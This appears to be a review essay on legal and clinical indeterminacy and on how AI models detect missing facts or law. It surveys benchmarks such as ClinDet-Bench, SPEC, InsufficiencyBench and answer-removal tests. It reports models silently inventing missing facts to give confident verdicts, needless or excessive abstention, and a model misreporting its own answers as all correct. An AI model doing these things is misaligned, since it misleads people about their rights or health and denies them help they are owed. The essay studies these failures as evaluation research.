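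Dworkin thinks law works similarly. He holds that a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a stronger case for it than for its opposite. A justification is better the more of the settled law it fits and the sounder it is as political morality. He admits that some questions in the game have no answer, such as what David's blood type is, because the novel has no bearing on it. But he argues that in a developed legal system, a tie on fit would be "so rare as to be exotic", and political morality would break most of them.

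*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that telling judges to apply a theory of justice is empty unless people can agree on what justice means. Dworkin partly anticipated this, accepting that a case tied on fit has no right answer for someone who thinks no political morality is better than any other. His argument shows that disagreement among lawyers doesn't prove that an answer is missing. But a person labelling test questions also needs a way to identify the answer and convince the other side, which his argument doesn't provide.

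The US Supreme Court has recently used language closer to Dworkin's. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts used to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that rule in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024), the decision depends on the premise that every statute has a "single, best meaning". A lawyer can't work out that meaning from the premise alone. An agency's reading is now less likely to settle the meaning of a statute that no court has interpreted, so the change may produce more open questions for a time.

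### What this means for labels

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) distinguishes epistemological indeterminacy, a limit on what people know, from ontological indeterminacy, a gap in the law itself. Roughly, Dworkin treats nearly all hard cases as epistemological, and Hart treats cases in the penumbra as ontological. Hart would say the subtenant's question has no answer to find, while Dworkin would say it has an answer that nobody has established. Either way, a model shouldn't tell her today that the law protects her, though it can say which side's arguments seem stronger.

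The two views differ more over how to grade an old answer. Suppose a model's March answer is that subtenants are protected, and the state's supreme court agrees in September. On Hart's view, the model predicted law the court had not yet made. On Dworkin's, the answer may have been right all along, and it could have been right even if the court had ruled the other way, since courts make mistakes. A test designer who grades the March answer by the September ruling therefore takes a side in the dispute and assumes the court was right. It is safer to record that the question was open until September and settled afterwards.

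Dworkin also doubts that real examples could settle the dispute, because other lawyers would contest any case that a scholar said had no answer. Such disagreement makes "no right answer" an awkward label for a test set, but lawyers can largely check a label of "no binding decision on this point as of March".

Using court rulings as labels is also a problem when the parties settled or didn't appeal, because nobody can know what the final ruling would have been. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) distinguishes these cases from legal indeterminacy. Its example is the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and the 17 judges of the Grand Chamber have the final word on the few that reach them. If a case stops at the Chamber, nobody knows whether the Grand Chamber would have agreed.

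Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of handling split votes when training a model to predict violations of the right to a fair trial. If a Chamber votes four to three for a violation, the label is "violation" under the method that follows the ruling, and also under a rule that one vote for a violation is enough. The label is "no violation" under a rule that one vote against is enough. Averaging the votes gives 0.57, and keeping only unanimous cases excludes this one. Models trained on these labels behaved differently, but it is hard to say which method was best because the test contained only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely with the training sample.

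### Unclear law and an ignorant model

*When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, a 2026 workshop paper on international law by Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, argues that more training data can fill gaps in a model but can't settle unclear law. It argues that when treaties place incompatible requirements on the same activity, the law itself is indeterminate, and a system should report this instead of choosing one reading.

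Their example involves three treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect marine organisms from a coastal state's waters and from the high seas nearby, guided by the traditional knowledge of an Indigenous community. They publish the genetic data, and a company uses it to develop a product. Nanda and colleagues propose three kinds of output:

- A definite answer. One treaty clearly requires notice to an international clearing house before anyone collects organisms on the high seas.
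- The competing obligations. Another treaty requires companies to share benefits with the community, but doesn't extend to knowledge about high-seas organisms. The high-seas treaty leaves its relationship to that duty unresolved.
- A warning that the list may be incomplete.

The warning matters because models search badly. The researchers cite an earlier test of four models on 15 questions, using a database of 377 treaty provisions. About 77% of the provisions that the best model returned were relevant, but it found only 53% of the relevant ones. It tended to miss benefit-sharing duties that depend on several overlapping conditions, which is also where the treaties interact most. A system that finds one side of a conflict and misses the other will report a definite answer to a question that is still open.

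The proposal is sensible, but Nanda and colleagues illustrate the three outputs with only one scenario and don't test whether a system can choose correctly among them. A conflict between treaties also doesn't prove that there is no right answer. They write that lawyers reach consistent results from inconsistent rules by reasoning with principles, which Dworkin would call looking for the right answer. Their better argument is about who should do that reasoning. If a model does it without saying so, a small island state with few lawyers may never learn that a more favourable reading exists.

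He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to measure how unclear a rule is. They ask how much reasonable interpreters disagree when they apply it to the same facts. If a share *p*ᵢ of the interpreters reaches each verdict *i*, the disagreement is the entropy

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose twelve lawyers consider whether the piano lessons are good cause for eviction. If they split six to six, the entropy of their answers is 1. If eleven agree, it is about 0.41, and if all twelve agree, it is 0. Entropy therefore records the degree of doubt about how a vague standard applies, which a yes-or-no label would lose.

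The experiments by He and colleagues used rules for AI systems instead of statutes, and language models instead of lawyers. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models, and five open models judged whether replies in real chats complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the chats. Telling every model to use the same interpretive method, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five rules that caused the most.

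Rewriting rules also helped. In a test with one model and twelve interpretive methods, changing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" lowered the average entropy from 0.337 to 0.016. A legislature can amend a vague statute this way, but a detector has to work with the existing wording. Low entropy can also mislead. If every interpreter had to read "good cause" narrowly, they would agree more often about the piano lessons, but lawyers would still argue over whether the narrow reading was correct.

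### Courts have to decide

A court can't refuse a case because the answer is unclear, although it can refuse one that it has no power to hear. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted. A doctor can wait for a test result, and a guideline panel can decline to make a recommendation, but a court has to decide. Legal systems therefore have rules for reaching a result when a fact or the meaning of a law remains unknown.

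For facts, the main rule is the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inadequate. Suppose the landlord sues to evict the piano teacher, and the statute requires him to prove good cause. He testifies that she plays at midnight, and she denies it. He made no recordings, and the only neighbour has moved away without leaving an address. The judge finds the landlord and the teacher equally believable and puts the chance that she played at midnight at 50%. In an ordinary civil case the landlord has to show that his claim is more than 50% likely to be true, so he loses and she stays.

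Suppose she has also claimed damages, alleging that he tried to evict her for complaining about the broken boiler. Now she has to prove his motive. The judge again finds the two accounts equally likely, so she loses that claim for lack of evidence about his motive, just as he loses his claim to the flat for lack of evidence about the noise.

The judge never found out whether the tenant played at midnight. "Did she play at midnight?" is still unanswered, but "Can the landlord evict her on this evidence?" has a definite answer, which is no. A detector that flags both questions because of the missing fact will abstain needlessly on the second. If she had asked before the trial, it could make the opposite mistake and tell her too early that the landlord can't win, when the neighbour might still produce a recording.

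The burden of proof resembles the confidence thresholds used in selective prediction. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold for answering at L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. When the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the civil standard, where errors against either side are treated as equally bad. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting L to 10 gives a threshold of about 91% for a conviction, although courts don't usually attach a number to "beyond reasonable doubt". Below the threshold, a detector withholds its answer, whereas a court rules against the party that bears the burden.

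Other rules deal with different gaps, including gaps in the law. He and colleagues describe those for vague and contradictory laws.

| What the court can't establish | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a notice that the landlord posted ever arrived | Presumption that properly posted letters arrive | The court treats it as received unless the tenant offers evidence against this |
| Whether teaching three pupils is the crime of "operating a school" without a licence | Lenity: a court reads an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour | The tenant is not guilty |
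| What conduct a very vague criminal law forbids | Void for vagueness | The court strikes the law down |
| Which of two contradictory provisions, adopted together, applies | Irreconcilability canon | Neither has effect |

These rules make many legal questions easier to answer than the underlying uncertainty suggests, but they leave some doubt. US courts generally apply lenity only if a serious ambiguity remains after they have tried other ways of reading the statute, and judges disagree about how serious it must be. If the tenant faced prosecution for operating a school, her lawyer might be sure that the statute was ambiguous and still not know whether the judge would apply lenity. A model also needs the rule on which party has the burden of proof. If it lacks that rule, it has a model gap, because the rule is usually available to look up.

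### Why the right reply depends on the role

A judge, a lawyer and an official could look at the same incomplete file and properly respond in different ways. The judge has to rule once the parties have presented their evidence, but the official may be able to investigate first. If the tenant complains to a city housing office about the eviction, its investigator can contact the neighbour before reaching a decision, which would be better than deciding against the landlord for lack of proof. Afane and colleagues make the same point about benefit claims, where inadequate evidence calls for more fact-finding.

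The tenant's lawyer can't rule on the case but can advise her on the odds. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law itself as a prediction of what courts will do. On his view, telling the tenant that she will probably win is as close to a legal answer as she can get before trial. Results from Lera and colleagues suggest that such advice is sometimes very reliable. When their model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received a forecast that confident. They also cite evidence that lawyers often judge their own cases badly. Honest advice therefore includes how sure the lawyer is and what might change the odds, such as finding the neighbour.

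A chatbot that the tenant consults is closer to the lawyer's position than to the judge's. It can ask where she lives and what the landlord says she did, explain how courts treat such cases, and tell her what evidence to keep. If it says that the landlord has failed to prove his case, it treats her message as the full record of a trial.

Test designers disagree on how to score the hedged conclusions lawyers often give. The labelling instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) treat any legal conclusion as an attempted answer, even if it includes uncertainty or caveats. Suppose a model tells the subtenant, "No court here has decided this, but you would probably win." That reply would count as an answer under those instructions, but it could count as an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition because it points out why the question is unsettled.

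## Missing facts: when the answer is determined anyway

A question can lack a relevant fact and still have a definite answer. Suppose the piano teacher's state lets a landlord evict a tenant only with good cause and a month's written notice, and her landlord phoned and told her to leave. Nobody knows whether she played at midnight, which affects whether he has good cause. But he hasn't given written notice, so he can't evict her based on that call, whether or not she did. A model that replied "it depends on how noisy you were" would be abstaining needlessly.

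A question is determinable if its answer is the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, point out that most studies of abstention ignore this possibility and assume that a model should abstain whenever information is missing. Their test includes incomplete cases both with and without a definite answer. They built it from medical scores so that they could tell the two kinds of case apart by arithmetic.

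### Checking the lowest and highest possible scores

A clinical score adds up points for a patient's findings, and doctors treat the patient differently once the total reaches a threshold. The CHADS2 score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Newer stroke scores have largely replaced CHADS2, but it is easy to calculate by hand.

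To find out whether a missing finding matters, calculate the lowest possible total, S_min, by assuming that the patient has none of the missing risk factors. Then calculate the highest, S_max, by assuming that the patient has all of them. If the threshold is T, the case is determinable when

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and not determinable when S_min < T ≤ S_max. Here is the rule applied to three fictional patients with atrial fibrillation:

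| Patient | Known | Missing | Possible score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 78 | Earlier stroke, no heart failure or diabetes | Blood pressure | 3 to 4 | Yes |
| Joan, 78 | No stroke, heart failure or high blood pressure | Diabetes | 1 to 2 | Can't tell |
| Peter, 60 | No stroke, heart failure or high blood pressure | Diabetes | 0 to 1 | No |

Ruth has 1 point for her age and 2 for her stroke, so she is over the threshold whatever her blood pressure is. Joan has 1 point for her age, and diabetes would take her to 2, so someone needs to check her records or test her blood. Peter's doctor doesn't know whether he has diabetes either, but doesn't need to find out, because even with diabetes he would score only 1.

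The check is quick because each finding can only add points. Ten missing yes-or-no findings could combine in 1,024 ways, but every total falls between the lowest and the highest, so only those two need checking. Legal rules are rarely this simple. A fact can help a claim under one provision and defeat it under another, so a lawyer may have to check the combinations separately.

### How models handle incomplete scores

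Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 scores that doctors use for conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and sepsis, and made 94 cases from them. In 32 cases every finding was given, in 30 some findings were missing but the answer could still be determined, and in 32 the missing findings could change the answer. A physician with ten years' experience wrote and checked the cases. The models had to say whether each patient met a criterion, such as "high risk", by answering "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine".

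The test also separates poor reasoning from gaps in a model's knowledge of the scores. Each model first had to explain how every score works, and the eight models did so correctly 88% of the time on average. Watanabe and colleagues then tested each model only on the scores it had explained correctly. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and o3-pro; DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2; Claude Opus 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro; and Llama 4 Maverick. All eight now have successors.

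Each model answered under three prompts. One asked only for the verdict, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one added a dire warning about the consequences of mistakes and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. Pooling the eight models' answers gives these accuracies:

| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but determinable | Not determinable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
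| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step with warning | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The models could therefore apply the scores almost perfectly when they had every finding, and they were usually right when the missing findings didn't affect the answer. Their main weakness was giving an answer when the available findings didn't determine one. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 11% of these cases, and the best model on them, Llama 4 Maverick, recognised 64%.

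The models made 125 errors when they reasoned step by step, and the physician could read their reasoning to see what went wrong. In 102 of the errors (81.6%), the model had filled in plausible values for the missing findings and based its conclusion on them. One case was a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score rates pancreatitis as severe if at least three of eight findings are abnormal. The man's age and three of his test results earned no points, and the other four results were missing, so his score could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing results and wrote that three of them would have to be abnormal for the case to be severe. It then answered "Not met" because the available results were reassuring.

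Another 18 errors (14.4%) came from treating missing information as decisive, either by abstaining or by assuming the worst as a precaution. GPT-5.2 made this mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10 and counts 7 or more as normal. The description omitted only muscle tone, and GPT-5.2 correctly scored the other four components, which add up to 7. Muscle tone can't lower that total, so the baby was in the normal range, but GPT-5.2 answered "Unable to determine" because one component was missing.

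Asking the models to check their own answers in a separate session didn't help. With the verdict-only prompt, o3-pro answered 11 of its 32 undeterminable cases correctly, then marked all 32 answers correct.

### Whether caution always costs good answers

Watanabe and colleagues found that models which did well on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, the Spearman correlation between the two accuracies was −0.45, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. They interpret this as a trade-off in which a model becomes more or less cautious overall without getting better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and write that reducing premature answers "inevitably" increases needless abstention.

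Their results don't quite support "inevitably". Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the warning raised accuracy on undeterminable cases for all eight models but lowered accuracy on determinable cases for only two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro got every determinable case right under all three prompts, while its accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 43% to 67%. Much of the correlation therefore seems to arise because some models are more cautious than others whatever the prompt. There were also only 21 to 32 cases per model in each condition.

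Watanabe and colleagues report that the models' most common error was to treat findings that a case didn't mention as absent. This is often the right assumption in an exam question, because the examiner is expected to mention anything important, so some of the errors may come from a misunderstanding about what an omission means. But worried relatives and rushed referral letters don't follow exam conventions, so a model that assumes unmentioned findings are absent will make the same mistake where it matters more.

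A deeper objection is that the rule ignores probability. Suppose one in five women like Joan has diabetes. A model that says she isn't at high risk then has an 80% chance of being right. By the formula from Kalai and colleagues, this justifies answering if a wrong answer loses 3 points (a threshold of 75%), but not if it loses 9 (a threshold of 90%). *ClinDet-Bench* marks the answer wrong in either case, because diabetes, though unlikely, would change the result.

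The strict rule seems right for Joan, because a routine test can show whether she has diabetes and there is little reason to guess. The probabilities matter more when nobody can get the missing fact in time. A doctor treating an unconscious patient with no records has to act on what is likely, but should still know that the score is a guess. A good detector would report both whether the answer can be determined and how likely each answer is, because a doctor who sees only a confidence figure of 80% can't tell that one test would settle the matter.

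### Missing facts in benefit claims

The closest legal counterpart concerns unemployment benefits, which US states pay to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department, which let them use its internal guide for the officials who decide claims. The guide sets out which facts an official must establish for each kind of claim and when to ask for more.

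They define the problem with a set of gaps. Let R be the legal requirements for a decision and F the facts in the file. The gap set is then

G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

and a system should decide only if G is empty. One of their examples is a worker who resigned within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Other employers in the area paid $32 to $38 for the same job. To qualify for benefits, the worker must show that the cut was unreasonable and that they objected to it. The file records the size of the cut and the employer's explanation, which was a tight budget. It doesn't mention an objection, or whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, which the guide tells officials to consider.

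Taken literally, the definition requires more facts than are needed to determine the answer. The piano teacher's landlord needs both good cause and written notice, and the facts establish neither, so G contains both requirements. But he loses without written notice, whether or not he had good cause. A workable system has to distinguish requirements that the facts contradict from those they don't address, and then check whether any unaddressed requirement could still change the result.

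Afane and colleagues' system, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), does this in stages. After a search step has found the relevant passages of law and guidance, three "agents" work in turn, each of them a separate run of a language model with its own instructions:

1. The checklist agent lists every requirement and consideration in the passages, without assessing the claim.
2. The verification agent compares each item with the file. It quotes the words that satisfy a requirement or marks it as unaddressed, and it judges whether each gap is critical.
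3. The supervising agent reviews these decisions and can overturn them. It checks whether the stated facts reasonably imply a missing one, and whether each remaining gap could really change the outcome.

If a critical gap remains, SPEC answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts the official should obtain. In the pay-cut case, the supervising agent would have to consider whether resigning within a week amounts to an objection. Under the instructions, the agents must accept undisputed facts, but they may not treat silence as proof that something didn't happen, which was a common error in *ClinDet-Bench*. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a decisive point, that counts as a gap.

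### How well the checklist works

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado law and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. They gave the same legal materials to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. With an ordinary prompt, the four systems identified an average of only 15% of the inconclusive cases. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the cases with missing facts, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. A real claimant given such a decision could lose their income while out of work.

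Models withheld an answer less often when fewer facts were missing. GPT 5.2 correctly did so in 70% of cases that lacked four critical facts, but Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7% of cases that lacked one. A file with a single gap looks much like a complete file, and a busy official is most likely to approve it without checking carefully.

The 15% figure partly reflects the prompt, which asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a question might be inconclusive. Afane and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing and not to assume unstated facts. With this prompt, GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on inconclusive cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, because it withheld answers that the facts supported. SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, reached 89% on both types of case.

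The overall scores depend heavily on how many cases are inconclusive. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which Colorado officials sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and they suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods would be even larger in practice. The last column below shows what overall accuracy would be if 87% of cases were inconclusive, and the last row adds an imaginary system that always answers "inconclusive".

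| System | Complete | Inconclusive | Overall, 56% inconclusive | Overall, 87% inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% | 18% |
| Sonnet 4.5, stricter prompt | 90% | 44% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 3, stricter prompt | 88% | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT 5.2, stricter prompt | 68% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
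| SPEC on Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Always "inconclusive" | 0% | 100% | 56% | 87% |

SPEC's lead grows against most of the alternatives, but it shrinks from 9 points to about 2 against GPT 5.2 with the stricter prompt. A system that never decided anything would do as well as GPT 5.2. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a detector in an office where most files are incomplete. Evaluations need to report accuracy on complete and inconclusive cases separately, as Afane and colleagues do. Some of the officials who asked for more facts may also have done so to be thorough, when they could have decided without them.

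The fairest way to measure what the checklist adds is to compare results on Sonnet 4.5, because SPEC ran on the same model with the same legal materials. With the stricter prompt alone, Sonnet 4.5 recognised 44% of the inconclusive cases. This rose to 75% when a single agent did all three of SPEC's jobs in one pass, and to 89% with three separate agents. So most of the improvement came from making the model go through the requirements explicitly, and an independent review added the rest. The results also depend on the underlying model, as SPEC decided cases too readily on Gemini 3 and less readily on GPT 5.2.

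These results have important limits. Afane and colleagues made the inconclusive cases by removing facts from complete ones, so they knew exactly which facts were clearly missing. In a real file, a supervisor's note might say that the worker "seemed unhappy" about the pay cut, and officials might disagree about whether that counts as an objection. The dataset also has no separate category for cases that lack a fact but can be decided anyway, the kind of case *ClinDet-Bench* tests. Afane and colleagues released their questions but couldn't release the Colorado guide, so other researchers can't fully reproduce the system.

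### Noticing what a client has left out

Unlike an official with a guide, someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice usually doesn't know which facts matter, so the model has to work out both what the law requires and what the user has left out. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests this with 202 attorney-annotated questions covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Of these, 58 are complete and 144 are variants of them that lack something material. The missing elements fall into eight categories and three "failure modes": switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Judging by their names, these are roughly a fact that changes which rule applies, a fact that decides whether a rule applies at all, and a fact without which the claim fails.

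The models' scores depend on which missing elements they identify. Recall, R, is the share of the truly missing elements that a model names, and precision, P, is the share of the elements it names that are truly missing. The F2 score combines them but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the attorneys list five facts missing from a question, and a model asks for four facts, two of which are on the list. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F2 score is 0.42. None of the ten frontier models in *InsufficiencyBench*, published in August 2026, scored above 0.46, and median recall was 0.44, so a typical model missed more than half of what a lawyer would have asked about.

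The F2 score is lenient towards models that ask too much. A model that asked for twenty facts, including all five on the list, would score 0.63, but few clients would answer twenty questions. So penalties for long lists don't fully explain the low scores. According to *InsufficiencyBench*, the models either hedged indiscriminately or made up the facts they needed without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

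People leave out facts in real consultations too. *LexPilot* (2026) tested how three advanced models respond when Chinese laypeople ask about civil disputes without giving essential details. The models alerted the user to missing details in only 4.2% to 7.3% of responses. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of responses, and in another 19.7% to 32.0% they gave generic advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it.

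Asking for a fact is also a different skill from using one. *DLawBench* (2026) has models interview a client over several turns and then write a memo. GLM-5.1 mentioned 77% of the relevant facts in its memos but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking case-specific follow-up questions. It picked up much of what the client volunteered but asked too little about the rest. Afane and colleagues cite similar results from outside law. In QuestBench, models that could solve logic and mathematics problems when given every value chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time when one was missing. On MediQ's clinical cases, simply prompting models to ask questions made their diagnoses 11% worse than having them answer immediately.

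A detector that flags "missing facts" therefore also needs to identify which fact to check. Joan's doctor needs to know that diabetes is the only one. A model that instead asks about Joan's diet, exercise and family history has technically abstained but hasn't helped her.

### When the missing piece is a law

Sometimes the client has given every fact, but the model lacks a provision it needs to apply to them. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies this with South Korean fire-safety rules, which often refer to definitions in other laws. For instance, a floor counts as "windowless", and may need extra equipment such as sprinklers, if its openings total no more than one-thirtieth of its floor area. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a decree on building, which measures from the centrelines of the walls.

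GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions. Each model was given either both provisions or only the one that refers to the other. With only one provision, the correct choice was that the question can't be answered, and the instructions explicitly said to choose this option if the provisions supplied didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time. The four open models, Exaone 3.5 7.8B, HyperClovaX 14B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, chose it between 43% and 54% of the time.

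GPT-4o was overcautious here too. When it had both provisions, it still abstained on 13.4% of questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the open models. But it answered only 1.3% of those questions incorrectly, compared with 9% to 15% for the open models.

Chae and colleagues also made sure that the missing provision was necessary by discarding 1,076 questions that a reader could answer from the first provision alone. This is the same check as the range rule, except that people do it by reading text instead of adding up points.

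Whether a missing provision matters can also depend on the facts. Suppose a floor measures 1,015 square metres by one definition and 900 by another, so that it counts as windowless if its openings total less than 33.8 square metres by the first or 30 by the second. If the openings total 20 square metres, the floor is windowless by both definitions, and the owner doesn't need to look up the building decree. If they total 32, it is windowless only by the first definition, so the owner needs to find out which one applies.

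Unlike *ClinDet-Bench*, this test withholds facts that a model may well have memorized. Nobody can know from memory whether Joan has diabetes, but a model may have learned how Korean law defines floor area. With no provisions at all, the five models got 56% to 67% of the questions right. A model that answers correctly from memory in the partial version gets no credit. This makes sense as a test of following instructions and relying on evidence, but the legal profession does know the answer, and some of the "hallucinations" must be correct statements of law.

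This also affects how to read Chae and colleagues' finding that further training on legal texts made the two Qwen3 models better at answering when given all the relevant information or none, but worse at abstaining when a provision was missing. They conclude that legal training makes models overconfident. That may be right, but the training also taught the models more law, so they may have known more of the correct answers from memory. Counting how many of the answers they gave when a provision was missing were correct would help to distinguish the two explanations.

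*CALRK-Bench* (2026), another test of Korean law, also tests for needless caution by varying which statutes the model is given. In 49 of its 279 questions, the model has every statute it needs, and the right choice is that no further legal reference is necessary. In the others, it has the wrong statute or only some of the right ones and must pick out what is missing.

### Who writes down which facts matter

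All of these tests require someone to have decided which facts matter. For CHADS2, researchers published a list of five findings and their points. Colorado's labour department wrote a guide for its staff, and attorneys annotated each question in *InsufficiencyBench*. Without that groundwork, nobody could tell whether a fact is missing, let alone whether the answer depends on it.

A list of the required facts isn't enough by itself. The models in *ClinDet-Bench* could recite the scores but still filled in missing findings, and the four systems in Colorado had the guide but still decided 85% of the inconclusive cases on average. The models did much better when the system forced them to go through the list item by item. In *InsufficiencyBench*, where models had to produce the list themselves, the best score was 0.46. This suggests that they struggle far more with that task, though the tests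 use different questions, models and measures.

Older legal software had the opposite problem. Afane and colleagues describe expert systems from the 1980s and 1990s that represented a statute as a decision tree, with a branch point for each relevant fact. When a fact was missing, the program stopped and deferred the decision. But experts had to translate each provision by hand, and the programs failed when a statute changed or a case didn't fit the tree. Language models remove much of that work because they can read a guide written in ordinary prose, though someone still has to write it.

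Where guides exist, they are often internal documents. Colorado's statute requires deciding whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", and the guide explains what to consider, such as whether other workers accepted the same cut. A developer with only the statute would have to guess at those considerations. Afane and colleagues argue that agencies may need to make such guidance available before developers can build reliable systems.

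Even a complete list answers only the question it was written for. CHADS2 can show that Ruth is at high risk of a stroke, but not that she should take an anticoagulant, because it leaves out her risk of bleeding. Doctors have separate scores for bleeding risk, two of which are in *ClinDet-Bench*, but these don't settle the matter either. For the mother who bled last month, the decision also depends on where she bled and how much she fears a stroke, so doctors would have to agree on which facts would change their advice before anyone could label her question determinable.

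## Tests that remove the correct answer

Listing the facts a question depends on is slow and takes expertise. The most common way to avoid this work is to use exam questions, which come with an answer key. Researchers delete the right option, keep the wrong ones and add a choice such as "None of the above". A model that understands the question should pick the added choice. A short program can edit and grade thousands of questions this way.

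### A medical item and a legal one

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a patient who has pain in the lower right abdomen and a scan showing an inflamed appendix. The original options are appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). In the edited version, "None of the above" replaces appendicitis and becomes the right choice, because the scan doesn't support the other three diagnoses.

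Du and colleagues made 2,382 such items from four datasets, using only questions with a single accepted answer and more than three options. They compared 23 models, which had to answer without reasoning first. Most had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing. This was true even of the most accurate models and of those that gave the same answer when the options changed order.

The legal item comes from Demir, who used CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding, a short statement in brackets of what that case decided. CaseHOLD blanks out this statement and offers five holdings to choose from. In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better only in hindsight, and it cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals decision from 2000. Demir replaced the true holding with one from another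 case, which treats seeking a remedy too late like raising a claim too late. The right choice was therefore "None of these", but all six generative models he tested chose the substitute, which sounds apt because the passage also seems to concern a remedy requested too late.

The medical item contains the evidence needed to reject the other diagnoses. The legal passage doesn't state what *Bernal* decided, so a model has to judge whether a holding fits the passage or remember the case. Models remember many cases. When Demir showed Gemini 3.8 Flash only the citation, it picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing the names and citations in the passages with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models don't depend on recognising the case.

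### How often medical models decline

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA. They removed the right answer from half of the questions in each set and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. When the right answer was missing, the models still picked an option 55% to 81% of the time on MedQA and 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA. Gemini picked one least often and Claude most often.

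A prompt that encouraged models to abstain when uncertain lowered the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it became less accurate on the questions that still had a right answer. The other four models lost only 1 point of accuracy on average, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain most of their improvement.

The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, an Indian medical entrance exam (MedMCQA) and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of real cases that ask "What would you do next?" The right answer was replaced with one of "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50%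 of the time when it was offered, "I don't know" about 25% and "I need assistance" about 20%, and otherwise chose a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues interpret this ranking as a reluctance to give up authority, since asking for help concedes more than rejecting a list. Part of the ranking has a simpler explanation. A model that can identify the right treatment and detect that it isn't listed can truthfully choose "None of the above", whereas "I don't know" would be false. Choosing a wrong treatment is still worse than any of the three abstentions, but the drop from 50% to 25% doesn't measure only willingness to admit uncertainty.

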